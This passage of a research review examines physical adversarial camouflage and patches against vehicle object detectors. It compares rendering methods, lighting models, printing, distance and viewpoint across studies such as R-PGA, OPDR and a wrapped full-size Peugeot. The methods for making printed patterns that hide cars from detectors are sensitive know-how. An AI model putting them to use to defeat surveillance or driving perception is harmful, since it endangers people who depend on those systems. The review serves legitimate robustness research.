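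A renderer that leaves out cast shadows draws the whole door with the values in the first row. Randomly changing the overall brightness can only replace all of them with the values in the second row.

Adding cast shadows without light from the surroundings creates a different error. The shaded half of the door becomes completely black, so changing its texture has no effect on the rendered image. The gradient there is zero, so renders with that half in shadow don't contribute to optimising its texture. A photograph would still show the stripes, with about half the former difference between them.

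Light that bounces between surfaces also matters most in the shade. If a sunlit red wall near the door adds 0.10 of red light, 0.03 of green and 0.02 of blue, the red light on the shaded half rises by 50%, from 0.20 to 0.30, while the blue rises by only 10%. On the sunny half, the same wall raises the red by only 10%. A renderer that leaves out bounced light would therefore get the shaded half clearly wrong, with only a small error on the sunny half.

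The rendering equation gives only the light that leaves the surface, so the simulation also needs a model of the camera. If the camera brightens the picture fivefold to show the shaded half properly, the sunny stripes would need values of 3.0 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1, and the camera would record both as pure white. A renderer that doesn't cap values at 1 would still show the stripes.

These figures describe what happens to the pixels. Only an experiment can show how much a detector's output changes as a result.

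### Learning light from a game engine

Game engines can draw convincing shadows, reflections and transparent windscreens, but they usually cannot compute how each pixel would change with the texture. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two early methods that work without these gradients from the engine. One trains a neural network to predict the detector's score for a given texture. The other searches for textures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates.

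Differentiable renderers supply gradients but typically simplify lighting. Hull and colleagues found only two works in their survey that attacked a model by changing the lighting, and they attribute this to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. They also note that differentiable renderers often lack simulation features, so researchers may optimise a pattern in one program and test it in another.

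In *DTA*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to imitate a game engine, which gave them both gradients and realistic lighting. They used CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, to render a Toyota Camry from eight sides at each of 75 locations, and repeated every view with the car in 50 plain colours. The network received an image of the car in one colour, along with a target colour, and learned to predict how the engine would render the same view in the target colour.

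The network turns the first image into four maps of the same size, each with red, green and blue values, and applies them to the new texture by addition, subtraction and multiplication. In effect, every pixel gets its own gain and offset. The gain can be low in shadow and the offset can add a highlight, so the method avoids the main weakness of changing the brightness of a whole image uniformly.

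The best network had a mean squared error of 0.00068, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This is a root-mean-square error of 0.026, or about 7 steps on a 0-to-255 scale. These images showed only the car against a blank background, so if the average includes the background, the error on the car is larger.

Each pixel the network outputs also depends on the new texture only at that pixel, so the network cannot represent coloured light reflecting from one patterned panel onto another. Because it is trained on CARLA's images, it reproduces any errors in CARLA's lighting.

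The pattern appeared to lose no strength when Suryanto and colleagues made a physical version. They optimised it against the detector EfficientDet-D0, whose AP on the patterned car was 0.34 in both simulation and photographs. The attack seemed stronger in photographs against a second detector, YOLOv4, whose AP was 0.76 in simulation and 0.61 in photographs. However, the simulation used a pattern optimised against YOLOv4, while the photographs showed the one optimised against EfficientDet-D0.

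However, the two tests used different cars and views. The simulation showed a Camry at 200 locations, from three distances and three heights. For the physical test, Suryanto and colleagues photographed a one-tenth-scale 3D-printed Tesla Model 3 from eight angles at each of ten places, with little variation in distance or camera height. The attack may have worked more easily in those photographs because of these differences.

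The physical test also did not include a car with a random pattern. In simulation, random colours lowered EfficientDet's AP from 0.98 to 0.62, more than half of the total fall to 0.34. Any bold pattern might likewise have produced some of the success in photographs.

### An adjustable material

Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, varied the light and material inside a differentiable renderer. The renderer uses Phong shading, a much simpler formula than the rendering equation:

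brightness = k_a i_a + k_d i_d (n · l) + k_s i_s (r · v)^s.

The first term is a constant that approximates all light from the surroundings. The second is the matte reflection of a lamp in direction l. The third is a highlight that is brightest when the camera direction v matches the mirror direction r and gets narrower as s increases. The k values describe the material and the i values describe the light. The formula has no term for whether another object blocks the lamp, so it does not produce cast shadows.

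Li and colleagues drew the light intensity at random between 0.2 and 5, and the material's reflectivity setting between 0.5 and 1.5. They also switched between a nearby lamp, a distant directional light and general illumination. This is still randomisation, but the renderer applies the changes to the object's 3D surface instead of the finished image. Li and colleagues did not measure the reflectivity of a printed sticker.

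In simulation, the pattern's success rate stayed between 96.3% and 97.9% as the light intensity rose from 0.5 to 5. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the test used the same renderer as the optimisation and mostly the same range of light. A simulated test also can't show the effect of any shadows the renderer leaves out.

For the physical test, Li and colleagues printed the pattern on a colour printer, cut it out and stuck it to a 1:24 scale model car. They took 100 photographs in three environments. The table gives the fall in AP from the plain car to the patterned one, so a larger number means a stronger attack.

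| Detector | Fall in simulation | Fall in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used for optimisation) | 0.891 | 0.553 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.520 | 0.466 |
| SSD | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| DETR | 0.683 | 0.670 |

The attack lost much more strength against YOLOv5 than against the other detectors. YOLOv5's AP on the patterned car was 0.088 in simulation and 0.442 in photographs. This may be because the optimiser exploited details specific to YOLOv5 and this renderer, and those details were lost in printing and photography. The parts of the pattern that affected all four detectors may have been better preserved.

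This reading is tentative because it rests on 100 photographs of one printed pattern. AP on the plain car also differed between the two tests, especially for Faster R-CNN, which scored 0.839 in simulation and 0.995 in photographs. But as with Huang, Dong and colleagues' printed objects, the size of the loss depended on the model as well as the surface.

### Realism around the pattern

Liu, Yan and colleagues combined two renderers in each image. CARLA drew the street and the unpatterned parts of the car, such as the windows and wheels. The differentiable renderer PyTorch3D drew the patterned parts, so that the optimiser could compute gradients for them. To find which pixels showed the pattern, they rendered a two-tone version of the car without directional lights, because highlights would have made the two tones hard to tell apart.

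The pattern itself therefore still had simplified lighting. Liu, Yan and colleagues randomly varied its brightness and contrast, as in ordinary EOT. They also adjusted how the flat texture wraps around the car so that the printed sheets would stretch less on curved panels.

They tested both improvements in photographs, which is unusual and valuable. They optimised one pattern without CARLA's images and another without the wrapping adjustment. They then filmed a 1:20 model car with each pattern on a turntable and counted the video frames in which a detector found the car.

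| Detector | Plain car | Full method | Without paired renderers | Without adjusted wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5% | 1.1% | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| SSD | 84.1% | 70.5% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| DETR | 80.7% | 20.5% | 39.8% | 47.7% |
| DINO | 58.0% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| DDQ | 78.4% | 14.8% | 28.4% | 23.9% |

Pairing the renderers helped against all six detectors. Faster R-CNN, the detector attacked during optimisation, had a detection rate of 9.1% with the pairing and 50.0% without it. YOLOv3 even detected the car more often with the pattern optimised without pairing than with no pattern.

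This is good evidence that realistic images can make a printed pattern stronger, but weaker evidence that physically accurate light on the pattern does so, because CARLA drew everything except the pattern. Removing CARLA's images also removed its street scenes, so some of the benefit may have come from optimising against realistic backgrounds. Photographs of real streets might have provided that benefit without physically based rendering.

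The wrapping adjustment made about as much difference as the second renderer, although it has nothing to do with light. If a printed sheet stretches in a way the simulation doesn't model, the pattern on the car has the wrong shape under any lighting.

The sample is also small. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of frames out of 88, so each result probably comes from 88 frames. Neighbouring frames from a turntable look alike, so they carry less information than 88 independent photographs. Each version seems to have been optimised and printed only once, and a second print could give somewhat different results.

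### Modelling direct and reflected light

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a renderer from their earlier work, OPDR (Optical Imaging Physical Process Driven Differentiable Renderer). It uses a BRDF to compute how the patterned surface reflects both direct light and light from the surroundings. For every training image, they record the camera's position and the scene's lighting from CARLA. OPDR renders the patterned car with those values, and the software then pastes the car back into the CARLA image.

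OPDR also softens the object's edges to keep gradients smooth. An ordinary renderer treats a pixel as either car or background, so a small movement of the edge changes nothing until the pixel switches. OPDR uses a smooth S-shaped function instead, which might make a pixel near the edge 70% car and 30% background. It handles overlapping surfaces in a similar way. Both are compromises to help optimisation, since real cars do not have blurred edges or become partly transparent where panels overlap.

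In their 2026 study, Liu, Wang and colleagues used OPDR to optimise one pattern against four detectors at once. They printed it on matte film, covered a 1:18 model car with it, and photographed the car from various angles and distances. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success in photographs | Loss in points |
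|---|---|---|---|
| The four used for optimisation | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 |
| Vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 |

The printed pattern kept between 86% and 89% of its simulated success rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to CARLA's 3D scenes not precisely matching the places they photographed. They propose using OPDR to reproduce the real test environment in future work.

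Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They attribute the loss to the description of the scene, not to how OPDR calculates reflection. Printing errors, the model car's shape and the camera could also account for some of the ten or so points. To separate these causes, they could photograph the test site in every direction, use those images as the lighting in OPDR, and see whether the simulated success rate falls to the rate measured in photographs.

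It is also unclear how much OPDR contributed to the gap being fairly small. In simulation, several older attacks became stronger when Liu, Wang and colleagues optimised them again with OPDR, but the test images came from CARLA, which had also supplied the lighting for OPDR. Other parts of the method also had large effects. Removing the penalty for abrupt colour changes lowered simulated success by 13 to 14 points, more than the loss between simulation and photographs. A pattern with broad, smooth colours might survive printing fairly well whichever renderer the attacker used.

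### Separating colour from light

R-PGA, a method Lou and colleagues published in March 2026, is a more ambitious attempt to make simulation match reality. It reconstructs the target from images at many angles using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the object as a cloud of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids and adjusts them until their rendered images match the originals.

In ordinary Gaussian splatting, each ellipsoid has a colour that can change with the viewing direction. This reproduces highlights, but it mixes the surface's colour with the light that fell on it. It also lets an attack's optimiser make the same spot one colour from the left and another from the right, which no ordinary sticker can do. Lou and colleagues found this problem in their own earlier version, PGA.

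R-PGA instead gives each ellipsoid an albedo, a roughness, a metalness and a surface normal. A BRDF combines these with the light to produce the image. The attack changes only the albedo, which is the same from every viewpoint, so the optimiser has to find a single pattern that an attacker could print.

Separating albedo from light is hard because different combinations of the two can produce the same brightness. If a matte surface reflects light equal to 0.30 of a standard lamp's output, it could have an albedo of 0.60 and receive half the lamp's light, or an albedo of 0.30 and receive all of it. Viewing the spot from another angle does not help, because its brightness stays the same. The software has to infer the albedo from the rest of the object, assuming that all its parts share the same surroundings.

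An error in the original albedo does little harm where the attack replaces that albedo with a new pattern, but errors in roughness or surface direction remain and affect every later rendering. Lou and colleagues mark the area for the pattern with stickers, such as plain red ones, before they photograph the object. The estimated roughness should still apply if the final printed stickers have the same finish as these, but the highlights will be wrong if they are glossier.

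### Relighting the car and its background

R-PGA takes its direct light from an environment map, a panoramic image that records how much light arrives from each direction. The map supplies L_i in the rendering equation. To render the car under an overcast sky, the attacker replaces a sunny map with an overcast one and keeps the same albedo. R-PGA approximates bounced light separately, and a visibility term accounts for blocked light.

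An environment map treats its light as coming from far away, so every part of the car is lit by the same map, except where the car itself blocks some of it. This works for the sun and sky, but not for a lamp close to the bonnet or the earlier example of a building's shadow that ends halfway across a door. To draw that shadow, the renderer would also need the building's shape and position.

Lou and colleagues first tried to reconstruct the materials of the whole scene, but the result collapsed because the edges of the scene appeared in too few images and errors in shape, material and light made one another worse. They therefore reconstructed only the car and used a neural network to repaint the background to match the new light.

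They trained this network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, covering 18 vehicle models and five kinds of weather. R-PGA's backgrounds therefore depend partly on the simulator that Lou and colleagues describe as coarse. The network may produce convincing backgrounds, but it learned the effects of light from CARLA rather than from real streets.

### Sampling hard conditions

A good average can also hide failures in particular conditions, and better images do not solve that problem. Lou and colleagues mapped the failures of three earlier attacks and found that they occurred in similar places, which suggests that some views are hard for almost any pattern. For instance, a view might show mostly windows and wheels, which carry no pattern.

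R-PGA divides the possible conditions into bins, each covering a range of camera heights, directions and distances under one environment map. It gives each bin a difficulty score, which starts at 10. Whenever the optimiser uses bin i, it updates the score:

new s_i = 0.5 × old s_i + 0.5 × current loss.

The loss is the detector's confidence in the correct class, so a high value means the attack is failing. R-PGA then chooses the next bin with probability

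P(i) = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ), with τ = 1.

The high starting score makes the optimiser try every bin early. If its first visit to a bin gives a loss of 0.5, that bin's score falls to 5.25, and each untried bin becomes about 115 times as likely as that one to be chosen next. Later, the scores depend mainly on recent failures. Three bins with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have probabilities of 47%, 32% and 21%, compared with 33% each under uniform sampling.

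Lou and colleagues prove that, if the scores equal the current losses, this sampling is equivalent to minimising

J = τ log Σ_i exp(L_i / τ).

J is never smaller than the largest loss, so lowering J lowers the upper bound on the attack's worst failure. In practice the scores are running averages of past losses, so the equivalence is only approximate.

The ceiling may also be too high to be useful. If each L_i is the confidence for one image, it cannot exceed 1. With M bins and τ = 1, J is at least log M, which is greater than 1 when there are three or more bins. The proof then guarantees only that the worst confidence is below a number greater than 1, which is true of any confidence. Summing the losses for several images in the same bin would make the method concentrate more on hard conditions. Lou and colleagues do define the loss as a sum over a batch, but the guarantee still depends on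 the range of the losses and the value of τ.

### What relighting added in simulation

The case therefore depends largely on experiments. Lou and colleagues removed one part of R-PGA at a time and tested the resulting patterns in CARLA. For this comparison, they also reconstructed the car from CARLA images. The test covered six kinds of weather, four distances, ten camera heights and eighteen directions, for a total of 4,320 images per pattern.

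| Version | Mean AP over six detectors |
|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.613 |
| R-PGA without relighting and separate materials | 0.126 |
| R-PGA without repainted backgrounds | 0.107 |
| R-PGA without sampling of hard conditions | 0.097 |
| Full R-PGA | 0.068 |

Removing relighting had the largest effect, nearly doubling AP from 0.068 to 0.126. But the attack without relighting still achieved 89% of the full method's reduction in AP relative to the plain car.

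The improvement in this comparison also has two possible explanations. Separating albedo from light allows optimisation under different lighting, and it also stops the optimiser from giving one spot different colours in different views. Lou and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by fixing each spot's colour while keeping the light constant.

The test took place only in simulation, so it does not show how much relighting reduced the fabrication gap. A method that handles CARLA's weather changes well may not handle a real lamp and a printed sticker equally well. Liu, Yan and colleagues' turntable test was much smaller but is more informative on this point.

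### A model car under three lights

Lou and colleagues also printed stickers with the patterns from R-PGA and five other attacks, and put them on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5. They photographed the car from all sides, at two camera heights and at distances of 20 to 50 cm, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m for a full-sized car. They took roughly 1,200 photographs for each method under strong, normal and low light, and ran YOLOv3, the detector they had used to optimise R-PGA's pattern, on the photographs.

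The table gives YOLOv3's AP for the plain car and four of the patterns. ACTIVE is a successor to DTA, RAUCA-E2E learns how weather and light change the car's appearance, and GCAC corrects for uneven sampling of viewpoints.

| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
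| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |

R-PGA had the lowest AP under all three lights, but its average lead was smaller than Lou and colleagues state. They name RAUCA-E2E as the closest competitor and report a lead of 0.061. In their own results, ACTIVE was closer, and R-PGA led it by 0.044.

The light greatly affected how well the patterns worked but had almost no effect on detection of the plain car. GCAC was nearly as strong as R-PGA in normal light, but it barely lowered AP in low light. Photographs taken only in normal light would have made the two patterns seem almost equally good.

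R-PGA was also sensitive to light. Its AP was almost twice as high in low light as in normal light, a difference of 0.179. The AP of ACTIVE, which lacks R-PGA's relighting, varied slightly less, by 0.153. There is therefore little evidence that relighting made R-PGA more resistant to changes in light, although it may have helped make R-PGA stronger overall.

Low light also affects how the camera records the scene. The camera may lengthen the exposure, which adds blur, or amplify the signal, which adds noise. A renderer whose environment map reproduced the dim light perfectly would miss both effects unless it also simulated the camera.

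R-PGA was still clearly weaker in the photographs than in simulation. It lowered YOLOv3's AP by 96% in CARLA, from 0.525 to 0.023, and by 69% in the photographs, from 0.913 to 0.284. The size of the gap is uncertain because the simulated test included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, where YOLOv3 often missed even the plain car. Still, an AP of 0.284 means the detector found the patterned model car fairly often.

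Lou and colleagues conclude that the physical test validates their reconstruction, relit backgrounds and sampling of hard conditions. The test supports the complete method, but it cannot show which part of R-PGA produced its lead, because the competing attacks differ in their patterns, loss functions and coverage of the car as well as their renderers. Photographs of the version without relighting, under the same three lights, would provide much better evidence.

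### Accurate physics with inaccurate inputs

Even a perfect solution to the rendering equation gives the wrong image if the materials or lights are wrong. In the first section's example, the red value in the file was 0.80, but the printed albedo was 0.55. A renderer using the file's value would make the matte red reflection 45% too bright under every lamp.

Errors can also partly cancel, because the equation multiplies the material by the light. If the same renderer made the light 20% too weak, the red would be only 16% too bright, and the image would look more accurate than either input. Once the attacker corrected the lighting, the full error in the red would return. A close match between one rendering and one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the simulation will match under other lights.

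An attacker could measure the printed material in advance, but would rarely know the exact lighting when a camera later captures the object, because the sun moves, clouds pass and other vehicles cast shadows. The attacker therefore has to optimise over many possible environment maps, as R-PGA does. A physically based renderer makes these random scenes more realistic, but the attacker still needs randomisation.

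How realistic the simulated effects need to be is an open question. *3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses effects that take much less computation. After rendering the object, it adds noise that increases with distance, changes the brightness and contrast of each colour channel, darkens part of the image with a soft-edged shadow, and covers other parts with partly transparent rectangles. Gradients can pass through all of these operations.

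The artificial shadow can leave one part of the pattern bright and another dark, which a change in overall brightness cannot do. But its mask depends on depth rather than on the position of a lamp, so the shadow may fall where no real object could cast one, or cover a highlight without dimming it correctly. If a detector responds mainly to the contrast across the shadow's edge, this crude version could be almost as useful as a physically accurate one. To test this, an experimenter could optimise the same pattern once with each kind of shadow, print both versions, and photograph them as a real shadow moves across the object.

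## The view that distance, viewpoint and the detector matter more

A printed pattern could fail even if the printer reproduced every colour exactly, the film had no gloss, and the renderer got every shadow right. A distant camera averages away fine detail, and an oblique view squeezes the pattern into fewer pixels. Uncovered wheels and windows may be enough for a detector to recognise a car. The detector may also be newer than the one the attacker optimised against. If these causes account for most failures, better inks and more accurate simulated lighting would recover little of the lost strength.

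Lu, Sibai and colleagues made part of this case in 2017, arguing that changes in distance would defeat most attacks on moving vehicles. Later evidence comes mainly from simulated aerial views, patches filmed from drones and a tall building, and one full-size car wrapped in an adversarial pattern.

### How much of the texture reaches the camera

Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many texture pixels fall within one image pixel:

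ρ = Rg / s.

R is the number of texture pixels along one side of the decal, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width in metres of the area that one image pixel covers. Their decal has 256 texture pixels along a 2 m side, so with g = 0.056 m, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or 7.17. Each image pixel therefore averages a block of about 7 by 7 texture pixels. The decal contains 65,536 texture pixels but fills only about 1,300 pixels in the image.

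A camera can show stripes only if each one covers at least one pixel. Here, each pair of light and dark stripes must be at least 11 cm wide. Narrower stripes blend into a single colour, however accurately the printer made them.

Tilting the view makes this worse. The simulated camera stays at the same altitude as it tilts, so it moves further from the vehicle. At 60° from vertical, it is twice as far away, which halves the decal's width in the image. Foreshortening then halves the decal again in one direction. The table applies this geometry, taking the simulated camera's altitude as its height above the decal.

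| Camera position | Size of the decal in the image | Texture pixels per image pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m up, looking straight down | 71 × 71 pixels | 3.6 |
| 40 m up, looking straight down | 36 × 36 pixels | 7.2 |
| 60 m up, looking straight down | 24 × 24 pixels | 10.8 |
| 40 m up, tilted by 60° | 18 × 9 pixels | 14.4 in one direction, 28.8 in the other |

An attacker can allow for some of this by blurring the texture during optimisation, as Shrestha and colleagues do, or by penalising abrupt colour changes. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports a digital test of patches laid around cars. Patches optimised without this penalty lowered the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains an object) by 33%. The reduction was 81% with a moderate penalty and 47% with a very strong one. Too much fine detail can therefore weaken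 a patch even before it is printed.

### Tilt, altitude and time of day

Shrestha and colleagues tested a decal made from their measured printer colours against SegFormer-B0, one of the models they had optimised it to fool. The table gives some of their simulated results. The altitude results include only views from nearly overhead, while the time-of-day results combine all tilts and altitudes.

| Condition | Images | Attack success |
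|---|---|---|
| Tilt of 0° to 10° | 357 | 28.9% |
| Tilt of 20° to 30° | 192 | 17.2% |
| Tilt of 40° to 50° | 328 | 4.0% |
| Tilt of 60° to 70° | 80 | 0.0% |
| Altitude of 19 to 30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| Altitude of 30 to 40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| Altitude of 40 to 50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| Altitude of 50 to 63 m | 55 | 3.6% |
| Morning | 367 | 17.4% |
| Midday | 1,036 | 11.8% |
| Evening | 397 | 10.8% |

Success fell by a factor of 19 between the lowest and highest altitudes, but varied by a factor of only 1.6 across the times of day. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any tilt or altitude, so the decline came from the adversarial pattern weakening. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that viewing geometry mattered more than lighting over the range they sampled.

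Most views in the tilt tests were outside the range the decal was made for, because Shrestha and colleagues optimised it only for views within 8° of vertical. A decal optimised for oblique views might have done better at 40°, although one that fills very few pixels cannot show much of a pattern. The altitude results do not have this problem, because the optimisation images came from a range of altitudes. However, those results come from only three vehicles, with 55 to 68 images in each altitude range.

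The comparison with time of day is weaker. The simulation had only three fixed times of day and clear weather, so it left out most of the lighting a real camera would be exposed to. Tests on its images also can't reveal errors in its lighting model, because the images contain the same errors. Shrestha and colleagues pasted the decal into each finished image, so the simulated sunlight never fell on it. The small effect of time of day is therefore little evidence that real light would have a small effect.

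Their photographs of model vehicles only weakly suggest that distance matters. The single success came at the closest camera position, which corresponds to an altitude below the simulated range. Only two photographs at that distance were usable for an attack test, too few to estimate a success rate.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much weaker a patch becomes when it has to work across many images. They optimised a separate patch for each of 24 overhead images, with no limits on its colours and no simulated printing. Every patch succeeded, and on average the model lost 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the patch covered. When they optimised a single unrestricted patch over 855 images, it succeeded in 58.3% of the same 24 images and removed only 6.5% of those pixels. Neither test involved a printer, so the whole difference came from requiring one patch to work across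 many images. Those images varied in vehicle and placement as well as altitude, so viewpoint accounts for only part of the difference.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the angle. In nearly vertical views, the success rate ranged from 1% to 88% across the segmentation models, a wider gap than any single model's decline over any 20° of tilt. The four detectors showed no clear dependence on angle, because the decal rarely fooled them from any angle.

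### Parts the pattern does not cover

A full vehicle wrap covers more of the car than a roof decal, but it still leaves the tyres and windows bare. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports how much this may matter at different elevation angles, where 0° is a camera level with the car and 90° would be directly above it. The table gives YOLOv3's AP in simulation.

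| Elevation | Plain car | ACTIVE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6% | 65.2% | 12.5% |
| 10° | 99.6% | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| 30° | 96.2% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| 60° | 45.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both patterns were weakest from ground level. The paper attributes this to the tyres, which are clearly visible from there and mostly hidden from above. That explanation is plausible, but the detector also found the plain car less easily from 60°, so a smaller effect was enough to hide the car at that angle. Hiding the tyres in the ground-level images, with and without the pattern, would test the tyre explanation.

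Distance had mixed effects in these experiments. From 5 to 15 m, AP rose from 14.6% to 37.0% for ACTIVE, but only from 1.2% to 3.9% for the new method. When the researchers printed the new pattern for a 1:24 scale model, AP fell as the camera moved away, so the attack appeared to get stronger. They suggest that the detector performs worse at long range and even bare tyres become harder to recognise. Distance therefore weakens both the pattern and the detector, and which effect is larger depends on the pattern, camera and range.

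### A full-size car

Most tests of printed vehicle camouflage use scale models. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a real Peugeot 307 instead. They used a pattern that an earlier project had optimised against YOLOv3, and printed it on matte PVC film to limit reflections. They took 394 photographs of the car outdoors, before and after wrapping it. They turned it to face each of the four compass directions, walked around it at two distances, and also photographed it from a rooftop about two storeys up.

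They ran six detectors on the photographs without retraining any of them. The table compares three of the six in simulation, on a scale model and on the real car. Each cell gives the miss rate, which is the share of cars the detector fails to find, first without the pattern and then with it.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
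| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

In simulation, the pattern raised the miss rate by 30.7 percentage points for YOLOv5 and 50.2 points for RT-DETR. On the real car, a Peugeot, the increases were 13.1 and 2.5 points, so the wrapped car was still easy to find. For two other detectors, the miss rate on the real car fell slightly after wrapping, from 14.1% to 12.7% for SSD and from 13.6% to 10.4% for Faster R-CNN.

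The scale model results don't fit a steady decline from simulation to reality. YOLOv5 missed the car less often with the pattern than without it, so the attack would seem to have backfired if judged by miss rate alone. But its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, fell from 97.4% to 45.1%. The pattern seems to have made the detector draw many wrong boxes without hiding the car.

Di and colleagues found that the detectors classified the car as a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase in some photographs, but as a related type of vehicle in others because its windows, wheels and headlights were uncovered. In one failed attack, the detector still recognised the car but its confidence dropped from 0.90 to 0.74, a change that the miss rate does not measure.

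On the real car, the miss rate rose by 13.1 points for YOLOv5, 5.8 for YOLOv8 and 3.0 for YOLO11, which seems to support the idea that newer models resist older patterns. In simulation, however, YOLOv8 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv5. RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, was the most vulnerable of the three detectors in simulation and the least vulnerable on the real car. Di and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on an object's overall shape than on its texture. If that were the main reason for RT-DETR's resistance on the real car, the detector should have been resistant in simulation too.

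### Why the Peugeot result has no single cause

The pattern on the Peugeot differed from the one that had succeeded in simulation. The earlier project had optimised the original for a differently shaped car, so Di and colleagues matched up the doors, bonnet, roof and boot, resized each region separately, and blended the joins. They also had to enlarge artwork sized for a 1:24 model, so a detail 1 cm wide on the model became 24 cm wide on the real car. A neural network called SwinIR filled in finer detail, which nobody had optimised to fool a detector, though it may look convincing.

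Rendering the finished texture on a 3D model of a Peugeot 307 would have shown how much strength it lost before printing. Di and colleagues do not report such a test, so stretching and enlargement could account for a small part of the loss or most of it.

YOLOv5 also missed the plain car far more often in simulation (28.8% of images) than in photographs (3.9%). When a detector is already close to failing, a weak pattern can make it miss the car, so the simulation may have made the attack look stronger than it was. One way to adjust for this is to count only the cars the detector would have found without the pattern. YOLOv5's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 40.5% in simulation, a loss of 43% of its detections, and from 96.1% to 83.0% on the real car, a loss of 14%. The adjustment widens the gap between simulation and reality from about 18 percentage points to 29, but it can't correct for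 how confident the detector was in each detection.

About a week passed between the photographs of the plain car and those of the wrapped one, while the film was being made and fitted. The light, background and exact camera positions changed in that time. Di and colleagues name this delay as one possible reason for the lower miss rates of SSD and Faster R-CNN, and it could also have raised or lowered the other detectors' miss rates.

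They took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car from late afternoon to twilight. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of these, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the pattern by hiding its fine detail, but their table has no evening results for the plain car. SSD missed the plain car in 14.1% of the daytime photographs, and a weaker pattern cannot explain why SSD found the wrapped car more easily in the evening than the plain car by day. The evening photographs were probably easier for some other reason, such as their distances or angles.

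The drone photographs are even harder to interpret. Di and colleagues took 26 from overhead, and in their examples YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard and two other detectors labelled it a mobile phone. They argue that the detectors have few other cues because the roof is fully covered and the wheels are out of sight. But they give no overhead results for the plain car, and in the simulation described above, YOLOv3's AP for a plain car was only 45.3% at an elevation of 60°.

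The attack looked strong in simulation but had little effect on this real car. These results cannot show how much of the difference came from the film, the light, the enlarged texture, the shape of the car or the choice of photographs.

### Patches filmed from above

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed 4-foot (1.2 m) square patches to a Jeep in the Californian desert and filmed it from a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). The patches were meant to produce false detections on their own surface and suppress detections of nearby objects. The researchers found no frame in 22 video sequences in which this happened.

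The printed patches kept at least some of their effect. Close-up photographs of them still produced many false detections, while a photograph of a blank white wall produced none. The patches also worked when Hartnett and colleagues pasted them digitally into the desert images, so the setting itself did not stop them from working. The researchers suspect the main problem was scale.

One of their training datasets consists of satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 m wide, about 40 times the width of the printed patch. At that resolution, the printed patch would have been only four pixels wide. The effect was also very sensitive to size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect.

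Hartnett and colleagues used EOT for only one patch, optimising it over sizes from half to twice the original. It did no better, but a 40-fold mismatch in scale is far outside that range. Their result is strong evidence that a large error in scale can ruin an attack, but weak evidence about how well a correctly scaled patch would work.

The detectors were not ideal either, because none of the four versions of Faster R-CNN that Hartnett and colleagues used had been trained on images from the test site. The version with no training on overhead images scored zero even on aerial photographs of plain cars, which is another reason not to conclude much from the snowboard and the mobile phones.

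Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had much more success from a similar viewpoint. They scaled the digital patches to roughly the size of the printed ones and optimised them on images of the test sites. One site was a street seen from a tenth floor, about 40 m up, and the other was a car park filmed by a drone at 60 m. They placed patches on the roofs of real cars or laid three long strips on the ground around the cars.

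The table shows how much the objectness score fell for a YOLOv3 detector retrained on overhead images. The ranges cover different cars, lighting and motion.

| Site and position of the patch | Fall in digital test | Fall in video of printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Street, around the car | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 25% to 79% |

The roof patches on the street lost no clear strength after printing. The strips around the car were stronger digitally but weaker in the video. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of view alter how the strips line up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. All the patches were printed on the same kind of paper, so the paper alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

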